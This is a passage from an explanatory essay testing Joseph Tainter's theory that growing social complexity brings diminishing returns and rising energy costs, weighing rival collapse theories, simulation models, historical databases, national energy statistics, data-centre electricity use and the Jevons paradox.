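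Tainter calls the heavier sowing and poor harvests intensification with diminishing returns. But Jacobsen and Adams blamed the harvests on too much irrigation, which had brought salty groundwater up into the fields. If so, the extra seed did not cause the poor harvests, and farmers may have sown more because the soil was already failing. The Assyriologist Marvin Powell doubts, based on the written records, that salt played such a role. In either case, the figures measure what people got from farming, not what they got from the officials who managed the canals.

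### Rival explanations

Diamond believes that societies damage the environment they depend on. In *Collapse*, he names five factors that can contribute to a society's collapse: environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of friendly trade partners, and how the society responds to its problems. He still calls deforestation a major factor in every past collapse the book describes.

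Tainter examined these cases one by one. Pitcairn and Henderson, two tiny Pacific islands, could not support people for long without outside supplies. He compares them to the International Space Station, where no historian would be puzzled by the astronauts' fate if supplies stopped. The Norse in Greenland faced a colder climate, and Inuit who lived differently survived there. Rome's mints burned tons of charcoal to the end, and forests were growing back in the late empire, which counts against other writers' claim that deforestation caused its collapse.

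Easter Island was Diamond's best case. The islanders cut down their forest, and Diamond argues that this left them without seagoing canoes, damaged their soil and led to war. Tainter answered that Polynesian rats had gnawed every palm seed anyone had found, so the palm forest may have died out anyway. In 1722 an islander's canoe still came nearly five kilometres out to meet a Dutch ship, and nobody had shown that erosion reduced the harvests. Tainter accepted at the time that the island had collapsed before Europeans came, but archaeologists have since found reason to date the collapse after European contact and to blame the diseases Europeans brought.

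Tainter complained that Diamond had looked for places where bad things happened and where he could construct a plausible environmental reason for them. The complaint is fair, and Leach had made much the same one about Tainter.

In Turchin's theory, a cycle starts when peasants multiply until land runs short, so rents rise and wages fall. This makes landowners richer, and their numbers grow too, until there are more nobles than the state has posts for. The state's finances weaken because it must support them, and rival groups of nobles fight over what is left. War, hunger and disease then reduce the numbers of peasants and nobles, and the cycle starts again. Slate Star Codex's review of *Secular Cycles*, which Turchin wrote with Sergey Nefedov, gives the length of a cycle as about three hundred years.

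Turchin's theory and Tainter's predict different outcomes after a plague. In Turchin's, each survivor has more land, and the state should recover once the number of nobles has also fallen. In Tainter's, fewer taxpayers have to support the same administration, so the state should be weaker. England after the Black Death of 1348–49 seems to fit Turchin's theory better. Wages rose, the nobility fought over the crown for much of the next century, and a stronger monarchy followed. Byzantium, which was close to collapse a century after the plague of 541, seems to fit Tainter's better. But Persian and Arab armies had attacked it in the meantime, so neither example is strong evidence.

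Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that domination is the main cause of collapse. In his account, elites seize control of common resources through coercion and stealth, and the resulting inequality makes states fragile. He expects more democratic societies to last longer and recommends citizens' assemblies and taxes on wealth.

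Each theory therefore suggests something different to look for in the record.

| | What should get worse before a collapse | What should make a society safer |
|---|---|---|
| Tainter | The benefit people get from each added cost | New energy, or simpler institutions |
| Diamond | Soil, forests and water | Fewer people, or better care of the land |
| Turchin | Land per peasant, and competition among nobles | A smaller population and a smaller elite |
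| Kemp | Inequality and the power of elites | Sharing wealth and power |

Kemp and Tainter differ most over complex societies that are relatively equal. Tainter would expect such a society to run into trouble eventually, even if it shared the costs fairly, while Kemp would expect it to do much better than an unequal one.

The Abbasid Caliphate shows how hard the two are to tell apart. It took power in 750, and under the caliph al-Mahdi (775–785) farmers in Mesopotamia owed half their harvest in tax, which officials sometimes demanded before the harvest was in. The caliphs often moved their capital and rebuilt it each time, and at Samarra they built a city 35 kilometres long in 46 years. As harvests failed, the caliphs demanded more tax. Between 788 and 915 the state's revenue fell by 55 per cent.

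Tainter blames the farming problems on mismanagement by the elite. Information about the failing fields either did not reach the rulers or did not change what they did, and he admits that nobody can yet say why rulers would undermine the farming they depended on. Under Kemp's theory, they could do this because powerful people can pass the damage on to others for a long time. Tainter can reply that the canals had grown too large for villages to maintain without the state, so they failed when the state did, which is a cost of complexity no matter who was in charge.

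Roman (2023) argues in *Theories and Models* that class conflict, bad rulers, invasions and shortages occur throughout a society's history, so blaming the last one before the collapse is a kind of cherry-picking. A good theory has to explain why a society became fragile when it did. Tainter's theory can, because complexity accumulates. But inequality and the number of nobles can also accumulate, so Kemp's and Turchin's theories meet this requirement too.

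### Two models that collapse

Two groups have tried to supply the mathematics that Tainter left out. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, treat a society as a chain of *stocks*, which are quantities that build up or run down, joined by *flows*. Their simplest model has two stocks, resources (R) and the economy (E), and two flows:

- production, which moves resources into the economy, equals *a* × R × E
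- depreciation, which turns the economy into waste, equals *b* × E

Resources start at 1 and the economy at 0.01. Early on, a bigger economy extracts more, so it grows faster. Then resources run low, production drops below depreciation, and the economy shrinks. The constants given for this model are 0.1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, but with these values the economy would shrink from the start, so the two were probably swapped.

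With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.1, the economy peaks at about 0.49. Production is 0.086 when the economy reaches 0.25 on the way up, but only 0.003, about 27 times less, when it passes 0.25 on the way down, because most of the resources are gone. This dependence on the path taken is called *hysteresis*.

Bardi and colleagues plot production against the size of the economy, which they use to represent complexity, and get a curve that resembles Tainter's. In a larger model, they add stocks for pollution and bureaucracy, which includes the army, the nobility and the priests. Bureaucracy takes from the economy and slightly increases production. This model also produces a collapse, which is more abrupt than in the simple model.

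They conclude that the results support Tainter, but the support is weak. Resources in the model do not renew themselves, so everything that depends on them must eventually shrink, with or without a bureaucracy. Theories of resource depletion have the same mechanism, and Diamond could use the model as easily as Tainter. The model also contradicts part of Tainter's argument. On his curve, a society that collapses can regain the benefits it had at the same level of complexity on the way up, but in the model it cannot, because the resources are gone.

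Bardi and colleagues also test the curve on Rome, using the size of the army to measure complexity and the state's income in coin to measure its benefits. But a state's income is what its subjects pay, so it is an odd measure of what they gain. By the fourth century the government was also collecting much of its tax in goods, so income in coin understates what it received. Their other examples include American whaling and Japanese fishing, where the number of boats kept growing after the catch had fallen. These are good examples of diminishing returns, but in single industries rather than whole societies.

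Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, built a model that is closer to Tainter because it has no depletion. It consists of 400 nodes, which stand for something like family lines, with random links between them. All of them start as labourers who produce energy. In each step:

1. The model draws a number for how good conditions are. It is usually close to 1, and a low number represents a problem.
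2. Labourers produce energy in proportion to that number. Those linked to an administrator are "coordinated" and produce more, because their output grows slightly faster than their number.
3. If energy per node falls below what the society needs, one well-connected labourer becomes an administrator, who coordinates others but produces nothing.

Adding administrators works well at first because each one coordinates many labourers who had no coordinator before. Later administrators are mostly linked to labourers who already have one, so the society loses a worker each time and gains little, an example of declining marginal returns.

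The main example raises the number of coordinated labourers to the power 1.05. On the generous assumption that administrators coordinate everyone, the society is short of energy in about 1 step in 85 when it has very few administrators and about 4 steps in 10 when it has 80. Each shortage adds another administrator, until nobody is left to work.

The model society collapses because of a rule that administrators never return to productive work. Schunck and colleagues defend the rule with Tainter's view that societies rarely reduce their complexity on purpose, but that view is disputed. They also tried letting nodes change role at random. When each node's chance of changing is above 1 in 400 per step, or about one change per step in the whole society, complete collapse becomes very unlikely. However, in the example they show, more than half the nodes end up as administrators and the society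 has only about half the energy it needs. It counts as surviving only because they define collapse as producing nothing at all.

In a model by Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues (2018), collapse becomes less common as societies grow more complex. This result depends on the assumption that the food supply limits the size of the warrior class, which keeps the elite from outgrowing what supports it.

The two models show that the theory can produce a collapse, contrary to Turchin's complaint, if either resources or workers run out and cannot recover. But many other theories would produce the same rise and fall, and Roman warns that elaborate models can become curve-fitting. A better test would be whether a model can predict something its makers did not build in, such as how long a state should last given its taxes.

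### What the databases show

Since 2011, Turchin and many collaborators have been building Seshat, a database of facts about past societies. In 2018 they published an analysis of 414 societies from 30 regions, covering up to 10,000 years. They grouped 51 variables into nine features, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. A single scale combining these features accounted for about three-quarters of the variation among societies.

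This gives Tainter evidence he lacked in 1988, because it suggests that the parts of complexity mostly grow together and that one can reasonably treat complexity as a single quantity. But the scale measures only how complex societies were, not what that complexity cost them or what they gained from it, so it can't show whether returns were falling.

Historians have also criticised the data. Edward Slingerland and colleagues objected to the use of research assistants instead of experts and to "data pasting", the copying of values from one entry to another. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues defended their methods in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* (2020), but in 2021 they withdrew the paper on religion that had started the dispute, after critics challenged how it treated missing data. The withdrawal did not affect the 2018 analysis. Scheidel writes with regret in *Toward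 a New Universal History* that academic historians still mostly ignore this kind of research.

Using Seshat, Jaeweon Shin and colleagues (2020) found that societies first grow mainly in size. Past a certain size, the *scale threshold*, they mainly improve their ways of handling information and exchange, such as writing, record-keeping and money. Once these pass an *information threshold*, societies grow in size again. Shin and colleagues suggest that this could help explain collapses with no evident outside cause, since a society might grow too large for its means of handling information.

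Writing and money seem to have made further growth possible after it had slowed. This partly supports Tainter, who thought that the need to process information helped to create complex societies. It fits less well with a single arch-shaped curve, in which each addition to complexity brings less than the last. Tainter can explain it as a second rise of the curve after an important invention, but his theory does not predict when such a rise will occur.

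The study most directly relevant to collapse is by Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and colleagues (2023). They applied survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how the risk of death changes with age, to two databases of premodern states. One has 324 states and the other, taken from Seshat, has 291. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off.

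A risk of ending that rises with a state's age means that states weaken as they age, because bad luck alone would make the risk the same at every age. Growing complexity could be the cause, but Scheffer and colleagues also list environmental damage, inequality and institutions that extract wealth for a few. Turchin's cycles of two or three centuries would fit the rising risk too. The databases include states that ended through conquest or a change of dynasty, and many of these endings would not be collapses by Tainter's definition.

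The levelling off may only mean that the weaker states have gone, so it could fit Tainter's theory even though complexity should keep building up. Suppose that half of all states have a 1 per cent chance of ending each year and half have a 0.2 per cent chance, and that neither chance changes. The average starts at 0.6 per cent. After two hundred years most of the weaker states have ended, and the average among the survivors is about 0.33 per cent. Because losing the weaker states lowers the average, the average can stay level while the risk to each surviving state rises.

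Scott Ortman and colleagues (2015) found increasing returns to settlement size in the Basin of Mexico before the Spanish conquest, whereas Tainter's theory might have suggested diminishing returns. They used archaeologists' estimates of population, house size and monument volume to test a theory first developed for modern cities. According to this theory, people in larger settlements meet more often, so output per person grows with roughly the sixth root of population. Doubling a town's population should then raise output per person by about 12 per cent. The evidence from houses and monuments was consistent with this.

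Ortman and colleagues found increasing returns to settlement size, which Tainter treats as part of complexity. Two replies in his defense have some force. Ortman and colleagues compare large and small settlements, whereas Tainter is concerned with what happens as one society adds officials, soldiers and rules over time. They also count monuments as output, whereas he counts them as a cost of keeping people's loyalty to their rulers. The larger houses are harder to reconcile with his theory, since they suggest that at least some households were better off. It seems that living close together can bring increasing returns even if governing a large territory does not.

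### From harvests to fossil fuel

Tainter's mechanism does not depend on farming, so this part of the theory could apply to an industrial country. Any government that spends its reserves on running costs will have less left for an emergency, whether those reserves are grain or the capacity to borrow.

The timing almost certainly does not carry over to modern states. The survival data end before fossil fuels changed most economies, so a rising risk over two centuries is weak evidence about a state whose energy supply can grow tenfold in that time. Modern countries also rarely annex one another, and annexation was one of the most common ways for an ancient state to end.

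A collapse today would also have different effects. In an agrarian empire most people grew food, so a village that lost its government could often go on feeding itself. In rich countries today only a few percent of people farm, and they need fuel, spare parts and bank payments to do it. Tainter's argument that collapse can benefit much of the population is therefore far weaker now. Data on ancient states cannot show how likely a modern collapse is, because there has been only one global, networked economy and it has not collapsed.

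Tainter accepts much of this. He wrote that better data and dating will not settle whether past collapses are a guide to future ones, because people's basic beliefs and short-term interests are at stake. But modern governments publish annual figures on energy use and output, so researchers can check the link between complexity and energy far more directly in modern economies than they could for Rome.

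## Whether more complex economies use more energy

Rich countries publish annual figures for their energy use but not for their complexity. Tainter never built an index of complexity, so anyone testing his claim on a modern economy has to choose a measurable proxy for it, and the result depends partly on that choice.

### Stand-ins for complexity

Chaisson's *Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities* (2022) measures a nation's complexity by the energy that flows through it. This makes a country that uses more energy more complex by definition, so the measure cannot test Tainter's claim that more complex societies use more energy.

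Counting occupations comes closest to what Tainter did. The US government's standard list had 821 detailed occupations in its 2000 edition and 867 in its 2018 edition. This 6 per cent rise probably reflects how officials drew up the list more than any change in how many kinds of work Americans do. The European censuses that Tainter cites distinguish more than ten times as many occupations.

Economists mostly measure an economy's complexity with the *economic complexity index*, which is based on exports. *Linking Economic Complexity, Institutions and Income Inequality* (2015) explains that the index combines the number of products a country exports with the number of other countries that export them. It is high for countries that specialise in products few others can make. A country counts as specialising in coffee, for example, if coffee makes up a larger share of its exports than of world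 exports.

*Economic complexity and the sustainability transition* (2023) points out two flaws in the index. It averages over a country's products, so a country that specialised in everything would score the same as one that specialised in a single product of average complexity. Scores from different years are also not comparable, although many studies compare them, because each score depends on what every other country exported that year. The review found that studies applying these measures to sustainability use such different methods that their results are often inconclusive.

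*Multidimensional Economic Complexity and Inclusive Green Growth* (2022) calculates separate complexity indices from exports, patents and research papers and compares them with emissions per unit of output. That ratio can fall while a country's energy use rises, so the comparison does not test Tainter's claim either.

Two other stand-ins for complexity are more useful here because researchers have compared them directly with energy use. One is the size of firms and governments. The other is the *entropy* of trade between industries, which measures how widely that trade is spread.

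| Stand-in | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of occupations | Variety of roles | How the roles fit together |
| Economic complexity index | Range and rarity of exports | Government, and services sold at home |
| Size of firms and governments | How many people work under one hierarchy | Variety of roles, and co-ordination between firms |
| Entropy of trade between industries | How evenly trade is spread | Everything that happens inside an industry |

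### Entropy and energy

An *input–output table* records how much each industry in a country buys from every other. In *Energy, Entropy and Economic Structure*, Proops (1979) used the entropy of such tables to measure how organised an economy is, reasoning that organisation and entropy are closely related ideas. A table's entropy, in bits, is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each flow's share of all trade. It is highest when every industry trades equally with every other.

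A related quantity, *mutual constraint*, is how much you learn about the buyer by knowing the seller. Two imaginary economies with two industries each show the difference.

| Trade between two industries | Entropy | Mutual constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Each sells half its output to itself and half to the other | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Each sells all its output to the other | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Trade is more varied in the upper economy and more tightly organised in the lower one. Tainter's definition of complexity covers variety "and/or" organisation, so either economy could count as more complex.

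A University of Texas thesis, *Relating energy use to economic complexity*, used entropy to test Tainter's theory. It calculated entropy for 40 countries in each year from 1995 to 2011, using tables from the World Input-Output Database, and compared the results with US government data on energy production and consumption, both for individual countries and for the world as a whole.

The design has two weaknesses. First, if entropy and energy use rise together, that fits equally well with Tainter's view that complexity creates a need for energy and the older view that surplus energy creates complexity. Second, the tables are coarse. *Constructing energy accounts for WIOD 2016 release* (2018) notes that the database's first version divides each economy into 35 industries. One of them combines software firms with lawyers, office cleaners and companies that rent out machinery, so much of what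 makes a society digital falls within a single row of the table.

*Leontief Meets Shannon* (2017) applied a similar measure to seven national economies. The measure reflected large changes such as industrialisation and deindustrialisation, and rapid changes in entropy seemed to accompany changes in the path of output in South Korea and the United Kingdom. Small changes in entropy had no clear relation to growth.

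The longest series is for the United States. Carey King, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, had written that Tainter's theory needed to be quantified for modern societies. In *Information Theory to Assess Relations Between Energy and Structure* (2016), he measured the entropy of American input–output tables from 1947 to 2012. The entropy rose, stayed nearly level for a long time and then fell. It was highest at about the time American energy use per person peaked in the 1970s.

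This looks like good support for Tainter, but mutual constraint, which measures how tightly industries are bound together, gives the opposite result. It fell until 2002, about when total energy use stopped growing, and then rose. By this measure, the American economy was least complex when it used the most energy. One country with one rise and fall also amounts to little more than one observation, however many years the series covers.

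### Energy and the size of institutions

Firms and governments direct most paid work, so their size is a rough guide to how much organisation a society has. *Energy and institution size* (Fix, 2017) compared this size with energy use per person across countries and over about a century in the United States. Higher energy use was associated with less self-employment, larger firms on average, and larger shares of the workforce employed by the largest firms and by the government.

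Fix explains this by the scale of technology. The largest power station today has 1.8 million times the capacity of an early prototype, and the world's largest oil refinery, at Jamnagar in India, employs 2,500 people on site. In the United States, larger power stations account for about half of the growth in electricity use per person between 1920 and 2015. Fix also estimated the labour needed to build about 500 power plants and generators, and found that it rose strongly with capacity. Running such facilities takes a hierarchy because, as Tainter argues, people can keep up with only so many others.

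Fix's model of hierarchy is less favourable to Tainter's theory. If every supervisor directs five people, and everyone at the third level or higher counts as a manager, a firm of 31 people has one manager, or 3.2 per cent of its staff. A firm of 156 has six, or 3.8 per cent. In this model the share keeps rising as the firm grows but never exceeds 4 per cent, so the increase in management per worker soon becomes negligible.

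On his blog, Economics from the Top Down, Fix writes that the government's share of jobs rises with energy use per person. He notes that this contradicts two common expectations, that governments shrink as economies develop and that their size depends only on politics.

The pattern also held in reverse in six successor states of the Soviet Union, where energy use per person and the government's share of jobs both fell steeply after 1991, although there was no world energy shortage. Fix concludes that the failure of institutions reduced energy use in these countries, and that institutions and energy use probably affect each other.

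Firm size is still an imperfect measure of complexity. If two firms merge, the average size rises even if everyone keeps doing the same work. A ride-hailing company's app may co-ordinate a million drivers, but statisticians usually class them as self-employed, so by this measure they count the same as street traders in a poor country.

### Three claims about complexity and energy

People who discuss complexity and energy often merge three claims:

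- A complex society needs some energy.
- A more complex society needs more energy than a simpler one.
- Energy use has to grow at least as fast as complexity does.

Tainter's theory depends on the claim that more complex societies need more energy, both per person and in total. It does not require energy use to rise in proportion to complexity, though some of his readers write as if it did.

Because there is no agreed measure of complexity, most researchers have compared energy use with economic output. *Interdependence of Growth, Structure, Size and Resource Consumption* (King, 2021) summarises work showing that the world's energy use rose roughly in proportion to its output from 1900 to 1970, and has since risen with about the two-thirds power of output. At that rate, when output doubles, energy use rises by about 59 per cent, so each unit of output takes about a fifth less energy. In work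 published by the University of Texas at Austin, King reports a similar finding for the total mass of the world's buildings, roads, vehicles and other goods, with the break at about 1973.

Comparisons between countries give a similar figure. The ecologist James Brown and colleagues, whom King cites, found that national energy use since 1970 has risen with nearly the three-quarter power of output. At that rate, a country with twice the output of another would use about 68 per cent more energy. Countries vary widely around this average. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attributes the variation among its members to energy prices, winter weather, distances, the size of homes and how people travel, none of which has much to do with complexity.

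A power of two-thirds or three-quarters means that energy use can grow more slowly than output. It still rises with output, as Tainter would expect if output and complexity grow together.

### Growth without more energy

Several rich countries no longer fit even that weaker pattern. The US economy has grown by about two-thirds since 2000, while its total energy use has hardly changed. The figures in the table are rounded from US government statistics. An exajoule is a billion billion joules, roughly the energy in 160 million barrels of oil.

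| United States | 2000 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use (exajoules) | 102 | 99 | −3% |
| Population (millions) | 282 | 340 | +21% |
| Output (trillions of 2017 dollars) | 14.1 | 23.3 | +65% |
| Energy per person (gigajoules) | 362 | 291 | −20% |
| Energy per dollar of output (megajoules) | 7.2 | 4.2 | −41% |

Economists call decoupling *relative* when output grows faster than energy use, and *absolute* when output grows while energy use falls. American driving is an example of relative decoupling. According to King's book *The Economic Superorganism* (2021), Americans drove 1,035 billion miles in 1970 on 80 billion gallons of fuel, and 2,665 billion miles in 2012 on 124 billion gallons. Distance rose by 157 per cent and fuel use by 55 per cent.

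Since 2000, the United States has shown clear relative decoupling, with its economy growing faster than its energy use, but barely any absolute decoupling, since its energy use has hardly fallen. Over the same period, Britain and Germany have cut their energy use considerably while their economies have grown.

Tainter's claim is about cost per person, so the one-fifth fall in American energy use per person is the hardest figure to reconcile with it. His defenders have three replies.

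### Imported goods

A country can reduce its recorded energy use by closing its steelworks and buying steel from abroad. Ordinary energy statistics are *territorial*, meaning they count energy where people burn the fuel. A *consumption-based account* assigns it to the country where people use the final product. If a Chinese mill burns 20 gigajoules of coal to make steel for washing machines sold in Ohio, the territorial account adds that energy to China's total and the consumption-based account adds it to America's. Researchers calculate consumption-based accounts by linking the input–output tables of many countries.

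Energy use can also be hidden within a country. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a former research office of the US Congress, observed that as the economy became more sophisticated, energy use was more likely to be indirect, occurring many steps before the product reached its buyer. In *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy*, Costanza and Herendeen (1984) divided the economy into 87 sectors for 1963, 1967 and 1972. They found that a sector's output in dollars closely followed its direct and indirect energy use combined, but not its direct use alone.

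The analysis treated households and government as sectors too, so the energy that workers use at home counts towards what those workers produce. This tends to even out energy per dollar across sectors. In any case, the national total already includes indirect energy used within the country, so only energy used abroad could explain why the total has stopped growing.

The energy used abroad to make America's imports is not nearly enough to support the claim that energy use must grow in proportion to output. If Americans still used as much energy per dollar of output as in 2000, they would have needed about 169 exajoules in 2024, roughly 70 more than they used. That difference is about two-fifths of all the energy China uses, while the goods China sold to America that year were worth less than 3 per cent of Chinese output.

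Smaller amounts of energy embodied in imports do matter for absolute decoupling. In consumption-based carbon accounts, the emissions embodied in America's net imports are roughly a tenth of its domestic emissions. If the same is true of energy, and if net imports embodied none in 2000, an assumption that favors Tainter, Americans' consumption would have required about 109 exajoules in 2024, up 7 per cent since 2000 instead of down 3 per cent. Energy per person would still have fallen by 11 per cent, and energy per dollar by 35 per cent.

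Imports make a bigger difference in Britain. Its carbon emissions at home have fallen by about half since 1990, but the emissions from what people there consume, including imports, have fallen by much less. Counting imports therefore removes some cases of absolute decoupling and shrinks others, but relative decoupling remains.

### Better fuels

Another reply is that people have switched to energy sources that provide more useful output per joule. A coal power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity, and a modern gas one more than half. Official statistics now count a wind farm's energy as the electricity it produces, so replacing coal with wind cuts recorded energy use by about two-thirds even if electricity use stays the same. On this view, the relevant measure is *useful work*, the motion, heat and light that people get.

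King reports that the efficiency with which Americans turned fuel into useful work rose from 6 to 11 per cent between 1945 and the early 1970s, then hardly changed until 2000. Efficiency therefore improved most while energy use was growing quickly, and stagnated just as output began to grow faster than energy use, so the timing does not fit well with efficiency gains as the cause.

Better fuels explain more of what has happened since 2000, as gas and then wind and solar power replaced coal. But they cannot explain why Americans generated about as much electricity in 2021 as in 2007 while their economy grew by about a quarter, because electricity is already the form of energy that does the most with each joule. Electricity generation has begun to grow again since 2021, partly because of data centres.

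### A late stage of growth

King replies that slower growth in energy use is to be expected of something that has grown large. Large animals use less energy per kilogram than small ones, without choosing to be more efficient. He thinks economies behave similarly, and that relative decoupling is a sign of approaching limits to growth.

He supports this with a mathematical model of an economy that has two industries, one extracting a natural resource and the other making machines. Even with no improvement in efficiency, output in the model grows faster than resource use for a long period. Some versions also have a short period of absolute decoupling, just before output and resource use both decline.

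The model shows that decoupling can happen without more efficient machines. It is not fitted to any real economy, so it cannot show that real decoupling happened this way. Absolute decoupling is also much shorter in the model than in Britain, where energy use has been falling for about twenty years. In the model it lasts six to nine steps, or no more than four years, since King matches about 150 steps to 65 years of American history.

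In *The Economic Superorganism*, King also argues that scarcity forced Americans to use less energy after the oil crisis of 1973. Energy use per household rose until 1972, and no politician had planned to stop the rise. From 1972 to 2017 the number of households grew by 89 per cent while their total energy use grew by only 34 per cent, so the average household used 29 per cent less.

Scarcity is a reasonable explanation for the first decade, when oil was expensive, but a poor one for the years after 2010. In King's data, household energy use fell again in those years even though American oil and gas production was booming and gas was cheap. Better insulation, appliances and lighting are a more likely cause.

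### Whether output is the right test

All these figures compare energy with output, but Tainter's claim is about complexity. Americans could have become richer without their society becoming more complex, in which case falling energy use per person would not be evidence against him. Two of the stand-ins for complexity support this possibility. The entropy of American trade between industries fell in the later years of King's series, and the government's share of jobs fell from about 19 per cent in 1975 to about 15 per cent in 2024.

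American society is unlikely to have become simpler, though. The Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 138,000 pages in 2000 to more than 180,000 in 2020, and the government now pays contractors for much work that its own employees might once have done. Tainter counts regulation as part of the cost of complexity. Measures that leave out regulations, contractors and software probably miss much of the growth in complexity since the 1970s, so the American figures are probably evidence against the claim that a more complex society must use more energy per person.

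Tainter could still reply that the energy used to maintain complexity has risen even though total energy use has stayed flat. Suppose that better boilers and cars save each American 30 gigajoules a year, while offices, courts, networks and the people who staff them use 10 gigajoules more per person. Energy use per person would fall by 20 gigajoules, even though the energy used to organise society had grown. To find out whether this has happened, researchers would have to separate the energy people use for organisation from the energy they use for warmth, food and travel, which national statistics do not do.

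## Whether digital technology adds to energy and material use

Data centres are one place where researchers can measure the energy used to handle information separately from other energy use, because these buildings full of computers do almost nothing except store, process and send information. Researchers have been estimating their electricity use for about twenty years.

### How much electricity data centres use

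In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated how much electricity the world's data centers used by adding up the consumption of their servers, storage drives and network equipment. The total rose by 6 per cent, from 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 205 in 2018. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 95,000 American homes use in a year.) The amount of computing grew to six and a half times its 2010 level over the same period, so the electricity used per unit of computing fell by about 84 per cent, or roughly a fifth every year.

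Much of the saving came from cutting waste. In 2010 many servers sat idle for most of the day while still drawing power. Operators learned to run several *virtual machines*, programs that each behave like a separate computer, on one server. Firms also moved work from small server rooms to huge data centres with better cooling. Lovins reports that for every 100 units of electricity used by servers, large data centres needed another 150 for cooling in 2007 and 56 in 2024. The best data centres now need about 2 units.

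Savings on cooling eventually run out. Cutting the electricity used for cooling from 150 units to 56 reduced a data centre's total from 250 units to 156, or by 38 per cent. Bringing every data centre up to the best standard would reduce the total to 102, another 35 per cent, and leave only 2 units of cooling to save.

Masanet and colleagues thought in 2020 that known efficiency improvements could let computing double again with almost no extra electricity. But Arman Shehabi and colleagues, in a 2024 report for the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, estimated that the electricity used by American data centres rose from about 60 terawatt-hours a year between 2014 and 2016 to 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023. They attributed much of the rise to servers with the specialised chips that run AI.

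Data centres' electricity use has also risen worldwide. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that they used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. A year later it reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that they had used 485 in 2025, a rise of 17 per cent, and projected 950 for 2030. In its latest outlook, from November 2026, it projected roughly 1,000 for 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

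| Data centres | Year | Terawatt-hours | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2010 | 194 | about 1% |
| | 2018 | 205 | about 1% |
| | 2024 | 415 | 1.5% |
| | 2025 | 485 | 1.7% |
| | 2030 (projected) | 950–1,000 | about 3% |
| United States | 2018 | 76 | 1.9% |
| | 2023 | 176 | 4.4% |
| | 2028 (projected) | 325–580 | 6.7–12% |

The share for 2025 uses the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). The world figures before and after 2020 come from different teams using different methods, so the table shows the direction of change more reliably than its exact size. Estimates disagree even for a single recent year. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives 447 terawatt-hours for 2025, rising to 565 in 2026. The gap between 447 and 485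 is more than half of the growth that the IEA found in 2025.

Data centres are clustered, so they use a much larger share of electricity in some places than they do on average. In 2023 they used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity and more than a fifth of Ireland's.

Data centres still use a modest share of the world's electricity. The IEA reports in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* that world electricity use grew by about 800 terawatt-hours that year. Data centres accounted for about 70 of these, or 9 per cent. Bloomberg, in *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), names industry, household appliances and commercial buildings as the main causes of growth. Over the next decade, air conditioning will matter more than AI. In a December 2026 article for the news site Carbon Brief summarising the IEA's outlook, Simon Evans writes that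 cooling accounts for 40 per cent of the expected rise in useful energy.

Electricity is also only part of the energy people use. The world's data centres used about 1.7 exajoules in 2025, or some 0.4 per cent of the energy that reached final users. American data centres used 0.6 exajoules in 2023, in a country that uses about 99. Counting the fuel that power stations burned to supply them might double the 0.6. Data centres therefore cannot have raised or lowered total American energy use much so far.

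Data centres' electricity use could rise quickly. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of an IEA outlook, fewer than 100 large AI projects would together draw 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain at its peak. If they ran at full power all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, nine-tenths of what the world's data centres used in 2025. Developers will probably not build all of them, and those they do build will not run at full power all year.

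### The rebound effect

The electricity used by computing equals the amount of computing multiplied by the energy used per unit. When efficiency doubles, each unit takes half as much energy, so total energy use falls unless the amount of computing at least doubles.

The *rebound effect* is the extra use that an efficiency gain causes, measured as a share of the saving people would have made if they had changed nothing else. For example, if an activity uses 100 units of energy a year and its efficiency doubles, the expected saving is 50 units a year.

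| Extra use because of the gain | Energy afterwards | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0% |
| 40% more | 70 | 40% |
| 100% more | 100 | 100% |
| 150% more | 125 | 150% |

In the bottom row, the gain in efficiency has increased energy use. Economists call this *backfire*, or the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he worried that Britain would use up its easily mined coal and lose its place in the world. Others answered that engines and furnaces were becoming more efficient, but Jevons thought this made matters worse. If a furnace needed less coal for each ton of iron, profits would rise and people would build more furnaces. Iron would become cheaper, buyers would want more of it, and the extra furnaces would burn more coal than the improvement had saved.

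Jevons's best example was Scotland, where ironmakers between 1830 and 1863 cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third while the total coal they burned rose tenfold. They must therefore have been making more than thirty times as much iron. Only the growth caused by cheaper iron counts as rebound, and Jevons's figures do not show how much that was. Britain also built its railways in those decades, and they would have needed a great deal of iron even without better furnaces.

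Tainter wrote the foreword to *The Jevons Paradox and the Myth of Resource Efficiency Improvements* (Polimeni, Mayumi and colleagues, 2008). In it he described Rome's conquests as a case of the paradox, since plunder made each war cheaper and the Romans responded by fighting more of them. He also gave an example from his own writing. In 1983 he bought a word processor, expecting it to save him work. On a typewriter he had usually produced two drafts of a paper, but on a computer he produced six to eight and printed most of them. He suspected that he was spending more time on each text than before, though he had not kept a log.

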